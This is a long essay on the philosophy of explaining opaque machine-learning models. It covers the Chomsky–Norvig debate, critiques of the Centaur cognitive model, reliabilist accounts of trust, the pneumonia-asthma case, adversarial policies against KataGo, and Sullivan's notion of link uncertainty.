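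Some of Chomsky's older claims about what statistics could not do have fared badly. In 1957 he offered "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order as an argument against simple statistical models of grammar. English speakers had presumably never encountered either, yet only the first is grammatical. Norvig trained a crude model on books from 1800 to 1954, and it rated the grammatical version about 10,000 times more probable. This result counts against Chomsky's claim about performance, but it doesn't explain what makes a sentence grammatical.

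Norvig concedes that a model can be accurate without giving insight. In a huge collection of English text, he finds that the spelling rule "I before E" is right about 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because words such as *science* and *species* are so common. A table of the frequencies of all four-letter sequences could be far more accurate than either rule, but it would give no concise insight into how spelling works.

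His example of the American Supreme Court is harder to reconcile with his position. When the justices convene, each shakes hands with every other. For *n* justices, the number of handshakes is

$$h = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Norvig also writes the handshake formula as a sum that counts each justice's handshakes with more junior colleagues, and as a table with an entry for each *n* from 0 to 9. He says all three describe the same theory because they agree for every possible number of justices, so anyone who prefers the formula must have reasons other than the theory itself. But he adds that the formula and the sum are more useful than the table for working out the number of handshakes if Congress adds a tenth justice. The formula gives 45, while the table has no entry for 10. If an explanation has to let us answer such what-if questions, as Woodward thinks, then the formula differs from the table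 in just the way Chomsky cares about.

### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

The cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin make this objection on logical grounds. Even if mechanism M produces behaviour B, a system that shows B may not contain M, just as a wet street may be due to a burst pipe rather than rain.

Two programs can sort the same numbers in different ways. *Insertion sort* takes the numbers one at a time and moves each back past the larger ones until it is in place, the way many people sort a hand of cards. *Merge sort* splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the results. Both return the same list, so nobody who sees only the output can tell which program produced it.

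Counting the steps that two sorting programs take can show that they work differently, even when their outputs are identical. Insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons on 1,000 different numbers in reverse order, but only 999 if the numbers are already in order. Merge sort makes about 5,000 in both cases. Psychologists use reaction times and errors for the same purpose, because two mechanisms that give the same answers may differ in how long they take and where they go wrong.

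Guest and Martin's point means that matching behaviour can't prove a particular mechanism. It can still be evidence for one, since scientists often have to reason from effects back to causes. A match supports one mechanism to the extent that its rivals were unlikely to produce the same behaviour. This is hard to establish when one of the rivals is a very large network, which can fit almost any regular pattern.

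Iris van Rooij and colleagues, including Guest, go further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They welcome AI as a source of concepts, formal models and proofs that help researchers build theories of the mind, but object to treating trained systems as such theories. They also offer a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the time needed becomes impractically long as the problem gets bigger. They conclude that any system built in the near future will be at best a decoy. Their objection doesn't depend on this proof, which is more doubtful because it has to allow for behaviour of almost any form, whereas real human behaviour may have structure that makes it easier to learn.

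### The Centaur model

Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments, is a concrete case for both sides to argue about. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) observe that most psychological models cover one narrow area. Prospect theory, for example, covers how people make choices but not how they learn or plan. To build a broader model, they transcribed 160 experiments into ordinary language. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 participants.

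They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict each participant's responses. They left the original weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. They computed the loss only on the participants' responses in the text.

The team trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. It predicted their choices better than the existing cognitive models in all but one experiment. The measure was the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the choice a person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the cognitive models 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56%. Llama nearly matched models that psychologists had designed for these experiments, despite having no special training on them, which suggests that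 a good fit doesn't require a theory of cognition.

Centaur also did well on some tasks outside its training data. One involved choosing repeatedly among three slot machines with unknown payouts, while the closest experiment in Psych-101 had only two. Centaur scored 0.42, where lower is better. The cognitive model, with settings fitted to the two-machine version, scored 0.98, barely better than the 1.10 for random guessing. In another test, the team had Centaur play the two-machine game by itself, feeding its own choices back in, and it won about as much as people do.

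Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, accept that Centaur predicts better than existing models and consider Psych-101 a valuable resource. But they argue that Centaur's makers did not test it severely and that it lacks the most basic limits of the human mind. A *Science* news story, included in Kritik Bakış's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), describes two of their demonstrations. Centaur recalled up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people commonly manage about seven, and they could prompt it to respond in one millisecond in a test of reaction time. Jeffrey Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock, which shows the same time as an analogue clock but has a completely different mechanism.

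Neither result is surprising, because the model's entire prompt stays available to it, so it does not have to hold digits in a limited memory, and it can write down a reaction time without taking that long to respond. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) makes both points. The same concern applies to models of reading. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) argues that mainstream language models are becoming less helpful for studying how people predict the next word. In such cases, improving a model's performance at a task can make it a worse account of how people do that task.

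Orr and colleagues have a deeper objection, which would remain even if Centaur remembered only seven digits. They work with *cognitive architectures*, programs such as ACT-R and Soar that represent memory, learning and other processes as separate parts. These programs rule out some behaviour. For example, none of them would allow people to remember long lists of words better than short ones. Centaur's method could presumably fit data with that pattern as easily as the real data. They also ask what anyone would have learned if Centaur had predicted badly. The fault could lie with the data, the training method, the architecture or any of the 70 billion weights, and none of these is a claim about the mind. They therefore call Centaur "not even wrong", a phrase from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli.

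Binz and colleagues report that, in economic games, Centaur predicted people's responses with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%. This shows that the finished model is tuned to people, but Orr and colleagues' claim is about the method. To answer it, somebody would have to train the same network on behaviour that no human could produce and find that the network could not learn it.

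Critics have questioned the performance itself too. In training and in most of its tests, Centaur predicts what a person will do next from everything that person did before. A stand-in for human participants has to generate a whole session on its own, which lets small errors build up. Musslick (2025) tested this on three tasks, including a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning, and concluded that Centaur is not yet a reliable simulator. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* covers a later study suggesting that the model was mainly good at memorising patterns. If so, some of its success may come from shortcuts like those that worry Ratti.

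The two sides also disagree about what brain scans show. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted scans of people doing one of the tasks better than Llama's did, although they had not trained Centaur on scans. Orr and colleagues reply that the analysis fitted a separate statistical model for each person and brain region. They think the result shows only that Centaur contains slightly more information relevant to the task, which any system that does the task must have in some form. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that anyone who infers human-like thought from human-like behaviour is relying on functionalism and must defend it explicitly. Functionalism is the view that what matters about a mental state is what it does, not what it is made of.

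Binz and colleagues don't appear to have published a formal reply, but they anticipated part of the criticism in their original paper. They present Centaur as a step towards a theory and leave the theory to future research. They also show how Centaur could help. In an experiment from an earlier study, participants chose between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts, some more reliable than others. The team asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain the choices. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

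This rule fitted better than the three strategies in the original study, but still much worse than Centaur. On a measure that penalises poor fit and extra adjustable numbers, where lower is better, the rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. The team then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings when a more reliable expert liked it. So the team replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which anyone can read and which scored 71.7.

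The weighted average is a candidate explanation because it predicts how a choice should change if the best expert's rating changes. The team revised this rule after looking at the choices it had missed, so data from new participants would test it more fairly. Centaur's contribution was to show that there was something left to explain. Bowers and colleagues could accept this and still deny that Centaur is a theory.

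### Problems that may have no short theory

Those who demand a theory assume that there is one to find, and Marr was not sure of this even for grammar. He thought that a speaker has to turn a structured thought into a sequence of words, which the listener turns back into something like the original thought. The rules of English might be only "wired-in conventions" for doing this. In that case, he wrote, an abstract theory of syntax could be an illusion that only approximates what many separate processes do. He compared it with Béla Julesz's elegant theory that people can tell two textures apart only if certain simple statistics differ. The theory fitted much of the data, but Marr believed that people actually tell textures apart through a collection of untidy processes.

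Norvig thinks that languages are the accidental products of evolution and cultural change, and that an adult speaker knows billions of facts about usage, such as that one says "the big game" and not "the large game". English speakers sometimes drop pronouns, as in "Can't complain", although Chomsky once proposed that each language has a setting for whether speakers can do this, so that Spanish has *tengo hambre* where English has *I'm hungry*. If Norvig is right, nobody will compress English into a few principles, and people who complain that a language model lacks a short theory are asking for something that does not exist.

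This is the best reply to the view, and it shows that a good explanation doesn't always require a short theory. But it is hard to apply to a particular case, because the success of a large model isn't evidence that nothing simpler would work. Someone could train a large network on examples of the Fourier transform until its answers were nearly perfect. Its weights might look too complicated to understand, even though mathematicians already had a short theory of the transform.

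The reply also supports trained networks less than it may seem to. The protein simulations Marr had in mind were long and messy, but their parts stood for amino acids, water and heat, so a researcher could change one and ask what the real protein would do. A Type 2 theory still describes the processes that produce the result. Centaur's weights do not stand for anything known in a human mind, and that would remain true even if the mind had no short theory.

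## The view that tested reliability is enough

A doctor who has to choose a treatment today may not care whether a program contains a theory of the disease, as long as it is usually right. The philosopher Alex John London defended this attitude in 2019, pointing out that doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not work out how it relieves pain until 1971. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium to steady patients' moods for more than half a century, and researchers are still uncertain why it works.

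London takes an example from Aristotle. Someone who has learned from experience that chicken is good for the sick will help more patients than a theorist who knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean. London adds that medical theories are often less certain than the effects they are supposed to explain. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials showed that this theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene, which many expected to protect them. They developed more cancer than the control group, and more of them died.

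He concludes that when causal knowledge is this patchy, doctors will harm some of their patients if they choose a less accurate program because they can understand it. But he doesn't think a good score alone is enough reason for doctors to trust a program, and he wants regulators to limit each program to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

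Maya Krishnan, another philosopher, argued in 2020 that people usually want interpretability as a means to some other goal, which they can often reach another way. For example, a bank's customers may want to know whether its lending program discriminates. An auditor could test this by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Krishnan's argument has less force when the goal is understanding itself, as it is for the psychologists who objected to Centaur.

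### Where reliability comes from

A run of correct answers could be luck, so people who hold this view need to say when a system deserves trust. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, do this for computer simulations and call their account *computational reliabilism*. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that tomorrow's cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. The drinker doesn't have to know how the machine works. Similarly, scientists could be justified in believing the results of a simulation that is opaque in Humphreys's sense.

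Goldman does not require people to show that the process they rely on is reliable. Durán and Formanek do, and they describe four sources of evidence:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation compares the results with the world, such as a simulated tide with the gauge at the port.
- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. In one comparison, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak. One represented individual people, while the other represented travel between regions and had a somewhat larger share of the population falling ill.
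- *A history of successes and failures.* Programmers keep the techniques that have worked and drop those that have not.
- *Expert knowledge.* Experts choose the assumptions and judge whether a result is plausible.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a weak source by itself because it can be idiosyncratic. They put more trust in verification and validation, which rest on mathematics and measurement. Climate scientists, however, have too little data to validate their simulations fully, so they have to rely more on expertise.

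Some of this evidence is weaker for trained networks. Verification checks a program against equations that somebody wrote beforehand. An engineer can verify that a computer does a network's multiplications correctly, but nobody has equations for recognising a tumour to check the weights against. Agreement between networks also counts for less when they learned from the same data, as D'Amour and colleagues showed with image classifiers.

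*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the account to machine learning and argues that accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To check that the network had not just memorised the photographs, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. Durán still considers the original network unreliable, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge connects crime with the distance between a person's eyes.

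For Durán, a reliable system therefore needs good technical performance, a sound connection to scientific knowledge, and acceptance by communities that have debated and tested it. These requirements make the view more plausible but also bring it closer to the views it opposes. Judging whether a network fits what scientists know about crime requires at least a rough idea of what the network relies on and what causes crime. Much the same evidence would reduce Sullivan's link uncertainty. Durán also does not say what to do when the signs of reliability conflict, as they do here.

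### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent test cases. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For any large number $n$ of clean trials, the bound is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A hospital system that used this network on a million scans a year could not rule out 300 errors among them. To show that the network fails less than once in a million cases, its developers would need about three million clean trials.

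The calculation assumes that the developers tested one network and reported the result. Suppose instead that they tested 20, each on its own 10,000 cases, and that all had a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000. There is a 64% chance that at least one would pass its test without a failure. If they published only that result, readers would have too much confidence in the network.

The bound also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. Suppose the network always fails on patients with a condition that affects one in 10,000 patients at the hospitals where the developers tested it. The test has a 37% chance of including no such patient. At a clinic where one patient in 20 has the condition, the network would fail on at least 5% of patients, more than 150 times the bound. The developers could find the problem by testing more patients at the original hospitals, but not if the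 condition never occurs there.

Machine-checked proof is the extreme case of reliability because the checker examines every step of a proof instead of a sample of cases. Nobody can check a medical program against every future patient.

### Patients with asthma

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions, but a more readable model trained on the same records had produced the rule that asthma *lowers* a patient's risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. If a hospital had sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk, they would have lost the treatment that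 kept their risk low.

Testing on held-out records could not have revealed this, because the patients in those records had received the same care. In Woodward's terms, sending asthma patients home is an intervention, and the link between asthma and survival is not invariant under it.

London replies that the predictions accurately reflected patients' risk of death under the care that hospitals normally provided, and that the mistake would have been to use them to decide who needed that care. He recommends testing a program on the exact decision it will inform, including a trial against current practice before doctors adopt it. He also warns that readable models can mislead, because a doctor who sees a plausible association may take it for a cause.

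His diagnosis of the mistake seems right. A trial would probably have exposed the mistake, but some asthma patients in the trial might have died. Caruana's team noticed the danger without a trial because the readable model displayed the pattern and doctors knew enough to find it absurd. The team also worried that the neural network had learned similar patterns that nobody would think to test for. They preferred a model in which they could correct the effect of asthma by hand, which fits Rudin's advice to use readable models for high-stakes decisions.

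### How weak programs beat KataGo

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. It still lost to programs that Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained solely to beat it, as they report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Each of these programs started with random weights and repeatedly played fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

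The first of these programs got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it was set to use. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The team then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained a second attacker. This one led KataGo into positions where it could capture a large ring of KataGo's stones. It won all 1,048 games against the protected version without look-ahead, and over 97% of games against KataGo with enough look-ahead to be superhuman. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, it lost 72% of the time.

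The attackers play Go so badly that human amateurs beat them. But the ring attack also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training to fix the weakness, but Wang and colleagues found that it persisted. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tests three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, most of which found new forms of the ring attack.

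A reliabilist can reply that testing exposed the flaw, since the attacks were in effect a very demanding test, and nobody had to interpret KataGo's weights to find it. KataGo also remains reliable against ordinary opponents. This is a good answer for a player who uses KataGo to review games, but it is less reassuring for a bank that uses a network to detect fraud, because criminals choose which cases the network receives and can keep repeating one that works. The rule of three doesn't help the bank, because it assumes that future cases resemble the test cases.

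The failed repairs are harder for a reliabilist to answer. The developers knew that KataGo mishandled rings and could give it many examples, but this did not fix the general problem. An explanation of why it misjudged them might have shown which other positions were dangerous, though knowing a fault's cause does not guarantee a repair.

### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Scientists already rely on instruments and experts whose work they cannot fully check. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that their reasons for doing so do not justify relying on networks. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on a network, but thinks that its test record cannot supply the justification either.

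Some instruments work through a physical process that connects them to what they detect. Seventeenth-century astronomers did not know how their telescopes magnified, but once they found the conditions in which a lens worked, they could count on light to keep behaving the same way. A Geiger counter works because radiation sets off an electrical discharge in its tube. No such process connects a neural network's answer to the world. The computer's circuits are physical, but they would carry out a bad network's calculations just as accurately.

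Other instruments, such as computer simulations, follow a procedure. Scientists may be unable to check each step of a simulation, but they know which equations it solves and when its method of solving them is sound. With a network, they know the arithmetic but not what principles the arithmetic implements, so they can't say when those principles apply.

Duede also distinguishes trusting a network from trusting an expert. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician says it is true. Duede thinks this is reasonable only because somebody has the proof and others can examine it. Even if a network had reasons for its answers, nobody could evaluate them in this way. Techniques that estimate how small changes to the input would affect an answer do not reveal reasons, and Duede notes that it is often unclear when these techniques are reliable.

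In Duede's terms, aspirin is more like a thermometer than a network. It acts through chemistry that was the same before and after Vane explained it, whereas a network may give different results for two very similar patients for no medical reason. But a drug's record can be incomplete even when its mechanism is stable. In the early 1980s, some eighty years after aspirin went on sale, researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness, in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. They did so without knowing the mechanism, by comparing children who developed the syndrome with children who did not. This supports London's view of how to find such dangers, but the link took a long time to find.

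Duede thinks relying on networks needs a new kind of justification, which might come from observing them and experimenting on them, as scientists do with natural systems. A reliabilist could welcome this, since experiments on a network also test it. Duede and the reliabilist would then disagree only about how much the experiments have to reveal about what happens inside the network.

### Whether people meet the same standard

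Judges and doctors are opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. People often decide by intuition and find reasons afterwards, and those reasons may not match what led them to the decision. Young (2022) reports a similar suggestion from Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that people object more to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

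In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli classes both humans and deep networks as systems whose operations are too complex to follow. He compares both to the problems for which Marr thought there might be only a Type 2 theory. When we ask whether a judge's sentence was justified, we are satisfied to hear that she wanted to rehabilitate an offender she believed was remorseful, and we do not ask about her neurons. Zerilli thinks an explanation of roughly this form is often enough for a machine's decision too, provided it tracks how the machine behaves.

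The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work Zerilli draws on, often illustrated such explanations with chess computers. We can predict many of a chess computer's moves by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win. The same assumption works for KataGo in ordinary games, but it would not lead anyone to expect a superhuman player to repeatedly give away a large ring of stones.

Hill makes a similar objection in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. Hill accepts that people may be just as opaque as machines, but argues that their opacity is more stable and more uniform. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments, so people tend to go wrong in familiar ways. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on very different data for different purposes. An opaque system might copy people's racism, but it might also discriminate in new ways that nobody has thought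 to look for. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard and describe two kinds of situation that call for one.

A driving test shows why the uniformity of human minds matters. An examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and doesn't need to check whether he would stop for a person in a chicken costume, because almost anyone who can see well enough to drive through town would recognise a person in a costume. She cannot assume this about a self-driving car, so the same test provides less evidence about the car, and it is fair to require more. This justifies much more testing, but it doesn't by itself show that the extra evidence has to come from an explanation.

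Doctors may also need to know when to overrule a program. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity in medical AI is a problem if it keeps a program from working on new patients or leads to worse decisions by doctors and programs together. Measuring a program's accuracy alone does not show whether those joint decisions are worse. A doctor who cannot tell the program's good advice from its bad may follow both, and might catch more errors with a slightly less accurate program that is easier to understand. Researchers can test whether this happens, so a reliabilist can agree that the doctor and the program should be tested together.

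### Costs that build up over time

Relying on many AI systems without explanations may cause problems that no test of a single system would detect, even if each system is reliable. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, introduced the term *intellectual debt* in 2019 for what people incur when they use an answer before they know why it is right. People used aspirin this way until researchers eventually explained how it works. Zittrain does not object to every use of unexplained answers, but he worries that machine learning lets people accumulate them much faster, and that systems nobody understands will increasingly depend on one another.

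One of his examples involves two sellers of a biology book on Amazon in 2011. One seller's program apparently set its price just below the other's, while the other's program set its price about 27% above the first seller's. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price of the cheapest copy to $1.7 million. Both rules were simple, and the cause was easy to work out once somebody noticed the price, but it might not be easy to work out if two large networks were setting the prices.

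In 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that AI tools may give researchers illusions of understanding. They worry that scientists could end up producing more while understanding less. A scientist may think she understands a phenomenon because she has a model that predicts it. She may believe that a tool is neutral when it reflects its data and its makers. She may also believe that she is exploring every plausible hypothesis when she is exploring only those that suit her tools. For instance, a psychologist who replaced human participants with Centaur would tend to study only behaviour that can be put into text.

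Researchers have begun to test parts of these predictions. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) examined about 41 million papers in the natural sciences and found that scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but that AI-assisted research as a whole covered a roughly 5% narrower range of topics. This fits the concern about exploration, but the range of topics scientists cover does not measure how well they understand them. AI may also have been most useful in fields that already had a lot of data, which could explain the narrowing.

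Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors' own skills changed at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI program to help find growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the program was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop, and skill at spotting growths differs from understanding why they form. But a hospital that tested only the program would have missed the decline. The researchers could measure it because doctors still performed some colonoscopies without AI.

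## The view that opaque models can still help us understand the world

A hospital may only need to know that a program's predictions are reliable, but a medical researcher also wants to know why people fall ill. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Emily Sullivan argues that opaque models can help with this too. She accepts that the people who build deep networks often cannot say how the networks reach their outputs. But she argues that this is a smaller obstacle to understanding than link uncertainty, the lack of evidence connecting a model to the real phenomenon.

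### Schelling's checkerboard

Sullivan's argument begins with a model simple enough to run by hand. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to understand why so many neighbourhoods are segregated, so he put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. In the version Sullivan describes, a coin stays where it is if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays even if five are of the other kind, but after enough moves the board still ends up segregated.

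Schelling showed that segregation could result from individual preferences alone, without racist institutions. This is a *how-possibly explanation*, which describes something that could produce a phenomenon. A *how-actually explanation* identifies what did produce it. To turn the first into the second, researchers had to find out whether such preferences influence where real people move. The geographer William Clark tested this in the early 1990s, some twenty years after Schelling published the model, and found limited evidence that they do. If he had found that institutional racism caused all real segregation, the model would have worked exactly as before, but it would not have explained segregation in any actual city.

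It makes no difference to any of this whether someone runs the model with coins or on a computer, or in which programming language. Sullivan makes the same point about factorials. To calculate 7!, one program keeps a running product:

$$1,\ 2,\ 6,\ 24,\ 120,\ 720,\ 5040$$

Another program starts at 7, rewrites 7! as 7 × 6!, then 6! as 6 × 5!, and multiplies only after it reaches 1. Both programs return 5,040, and a climate scientist whose model uses factorials doesn't need to know which one it runs. Sullivan calls this kind of gap in knowledge an *implementation black box*.

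Sullivan accepts that some black boxes do prevent understanding. If we knew only that Schelling's program turns a mixed board into a clustered one, we would learn nothing about segregation, because we wouldn't know that it moves coins according to preferences about their neighbours. But she denies that deep networks are that opaque. Developers choose the data and the training method, and they test the result on new cases. They can also use *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. Such a map might show that a network tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Sullivan thinks that this rough knowledge of a network is enough for us to use it to understand something else, provided that good evidence links the two.

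### Three networks

To show that the link matters more than opacity, Sullivan compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

The first is Deep Patient, which researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. They tested it on 78 medical problems, and it did well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. But it predicted uncomplicated diabetes less well. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so how often a patient had been tested was little help in identifying who would develop it. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, not only the development of disease. She thinks it can suggest hypotheses for medical research but cannot yet explain why a particular patient fell ill.

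The second network classifies photographs of moles, and its developers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. The link is much stronger here because doctors already know a lot about how melanoma looks and use a mole's appearance to decide whether to take a biopsy. Sullivan thinks doctors can use the network to understand why a particular mole needs one. She notes that this applies mainly to white patients, since the training photographs showed mostly white skin.

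The third network is from a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, who used photographs of white Americans from dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, the network picked out the gay man 91% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For women, the figure was 83%. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for the theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and face shape. But they also noted that the network used grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. Sullivan adds that other research counts against the theory. The network may show that people's self-described orientation can be guessed from such photographs, but it doesn't help explain why they have that orientation.

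Sullivan concludes that the difference in understanding must come from the links, since the opacity is the same. The comparison supports the claim that links matter, but it can't show that opacity is irrelevant. If three plants stand in the same dim corner and the one that gets the most water grows best, we learn that water matters, but all three may still have had too little light.

The melanoma case is also weaker than it looks. Dermatologists' knowledge supports the link only if the network relies on the mole's appearance, and the same knowledge was available for the skin-cancer classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks. Developers could test whether a classifier relies on ink by erasing it from the photographs and checking whether the answers change. Sullivan could describe this as testing the link from outside, since nobody has to read the weights. But the developers would also learn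 something about how the network works, and her critics think she cannot separate that knowledge from knowledge of the link.

### Whether we have to understand the network

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart argue that explaining something with a network does require a better understanding of networks than we have. They begin with the factorial example. A programmer knows what a factorial is and can check that a program computes it correctly, whatever method it uses. A network that recognises handwritten digits is different. Even if each image is only 28 pixels wide and 28 high, and every pixel is black or white, the number of possible images is

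$$2^{28 \times 28} = 2^{784} \approx 10^{236}$$

Nobody has a rule that determines which images show a 7. We can check a network's answers on images we have labelled, but we don't know the function it computes in the way we know the factorial function. Schelling's model of segregation differs from a network in this respect, because Schelling chose its rules himself and could state them in a sentence.

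Räz and Beisbart also object that researchers do not fully know why networks succeed on new data, so they can't rule out that a given network succeeds for the wrong reasons. They suggest that a mathematical guarantee of good performance even in the worst case would give scientists more confidence. It might, but it would not have solved the asthma problem in the pneumonia records. A network guaranteed to predict deaths accurately among patients who received the usual care could still mislead a doctor deciding whom to treat. To avoid this mistake, the doctor would need to know what that network relied on, which a general theory of why networks succeed might not reveal.

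Räz and Beisbart's objection about how-possibly explanations is harder to answer. Sullivan credits Deep Patient with explaining how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from medical records. Räz and Beisbart reply that this explains how prediction is possible, not how the illness is. Schelling proposed a mechanism that could produce segregation, but Deep Patient provides no such mechanism for schizophrenia. Researchers may be able to use it to find patterns worth investigating, which Räz and Beisbart agree is useful, but Schelling's model offered more than that even before anyone had tested it.

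### Missing evidence and the wrong target

Michael Tamir and Elay Shech accept much of Sullivan's view but think it conflates different kinds of irrelevance and of link uncertainty. The color of the ink on a subway map doesn't matter, but the connections between stations do. They think some of what Sullivan calls implementation is more like the connections than the ink, although it can also be irrelevant for some purposes. In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (2022), Sullivan replies that no detail is relevant or irrelevant in itself. The programming language of Schelling's model is irrelevant to someone studying segregation, but a programming language may be very relevant to someone studying why software fails.

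Tamir and Shech also distinguish two ways the link between a model and a phenomenon can be uncertain. Researchers may lack evidence that the two are connected, or the model and its data may fail to represent what the researchers wanted to study. Sullivan's example of the second problem is the pneumonia network, which predicted deaths under existing treatment, but the researchers also wanted help planning treatment.

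Sullivan welcomes this distinction but suspects that it doesn't change how opacity affects understanding. She expects scientists to validate a network mostly with evidence from outside it, for example by comparing it with other models, including readable ones. Researchers discovered the asthma problem roughly this way, but only by looking inside the readable model. If this counts as outside evidence, Sullivan's position is compatible with a good deal of interpretability research, as long as the researchers interpret a different model from the one they use.

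The last disagreement is about what a network can help us understand. Tamir and Shech propose that it can help us understand only the relationships between features in the data, and they think it is inappropriate to expect such a model to explain why a feature is predictive. Sullivan answers that scientists use these relationships to form hypotheses about causes, which other research can then support. She agrees that the network does not establish causes by itself.

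### Trusting that an explanation exists

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), Beisbart writes that to understand why something is the case, a scientist must have an explanation that is at least roughly correct, accept it for good reasons, and be able to reason with it, for instance by working out what would happen if the facts were slightly different. He then considers a scientist who has trained a reliable network but knows little about what it does with its inputs.

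Beisbart's main example is weather forecasting. In 2021, Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained 32 neural networks on past weather, using almost no meteorology, and their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European weather model. Beisbart treats such a forecast as an argument with two premises. The first gives today's weather, and the second states that later weather depends on today's in the way the network calculates. The forecast follows from these premises, but the second does not mention any known law, cause or mechanism.

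Programmers build the Navier–Stokes equations into a conventional weather simulation. These equations describe how fluids flow and also apply to water in a pipe, so a meteorologist knows that the simulation contains explanatory laws. She might have good reasons to believe that a network contains an explanation too, and still not know what the explanation is. Beisbart compares this to trusting that Berta knows where the party is without knowing where it is yourself.

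If he is right, removing link uncertainty might not help, which is a problem for Sullivan. Meteorologists could have overwhelming evidence that a network tracks real correlations in the atmosphere and still have no explanation of tomorrow's storm. He adds that researchers found Newton's law of gravitation in a recent network, but that the network already had much of Newtonian mechanics built into it.

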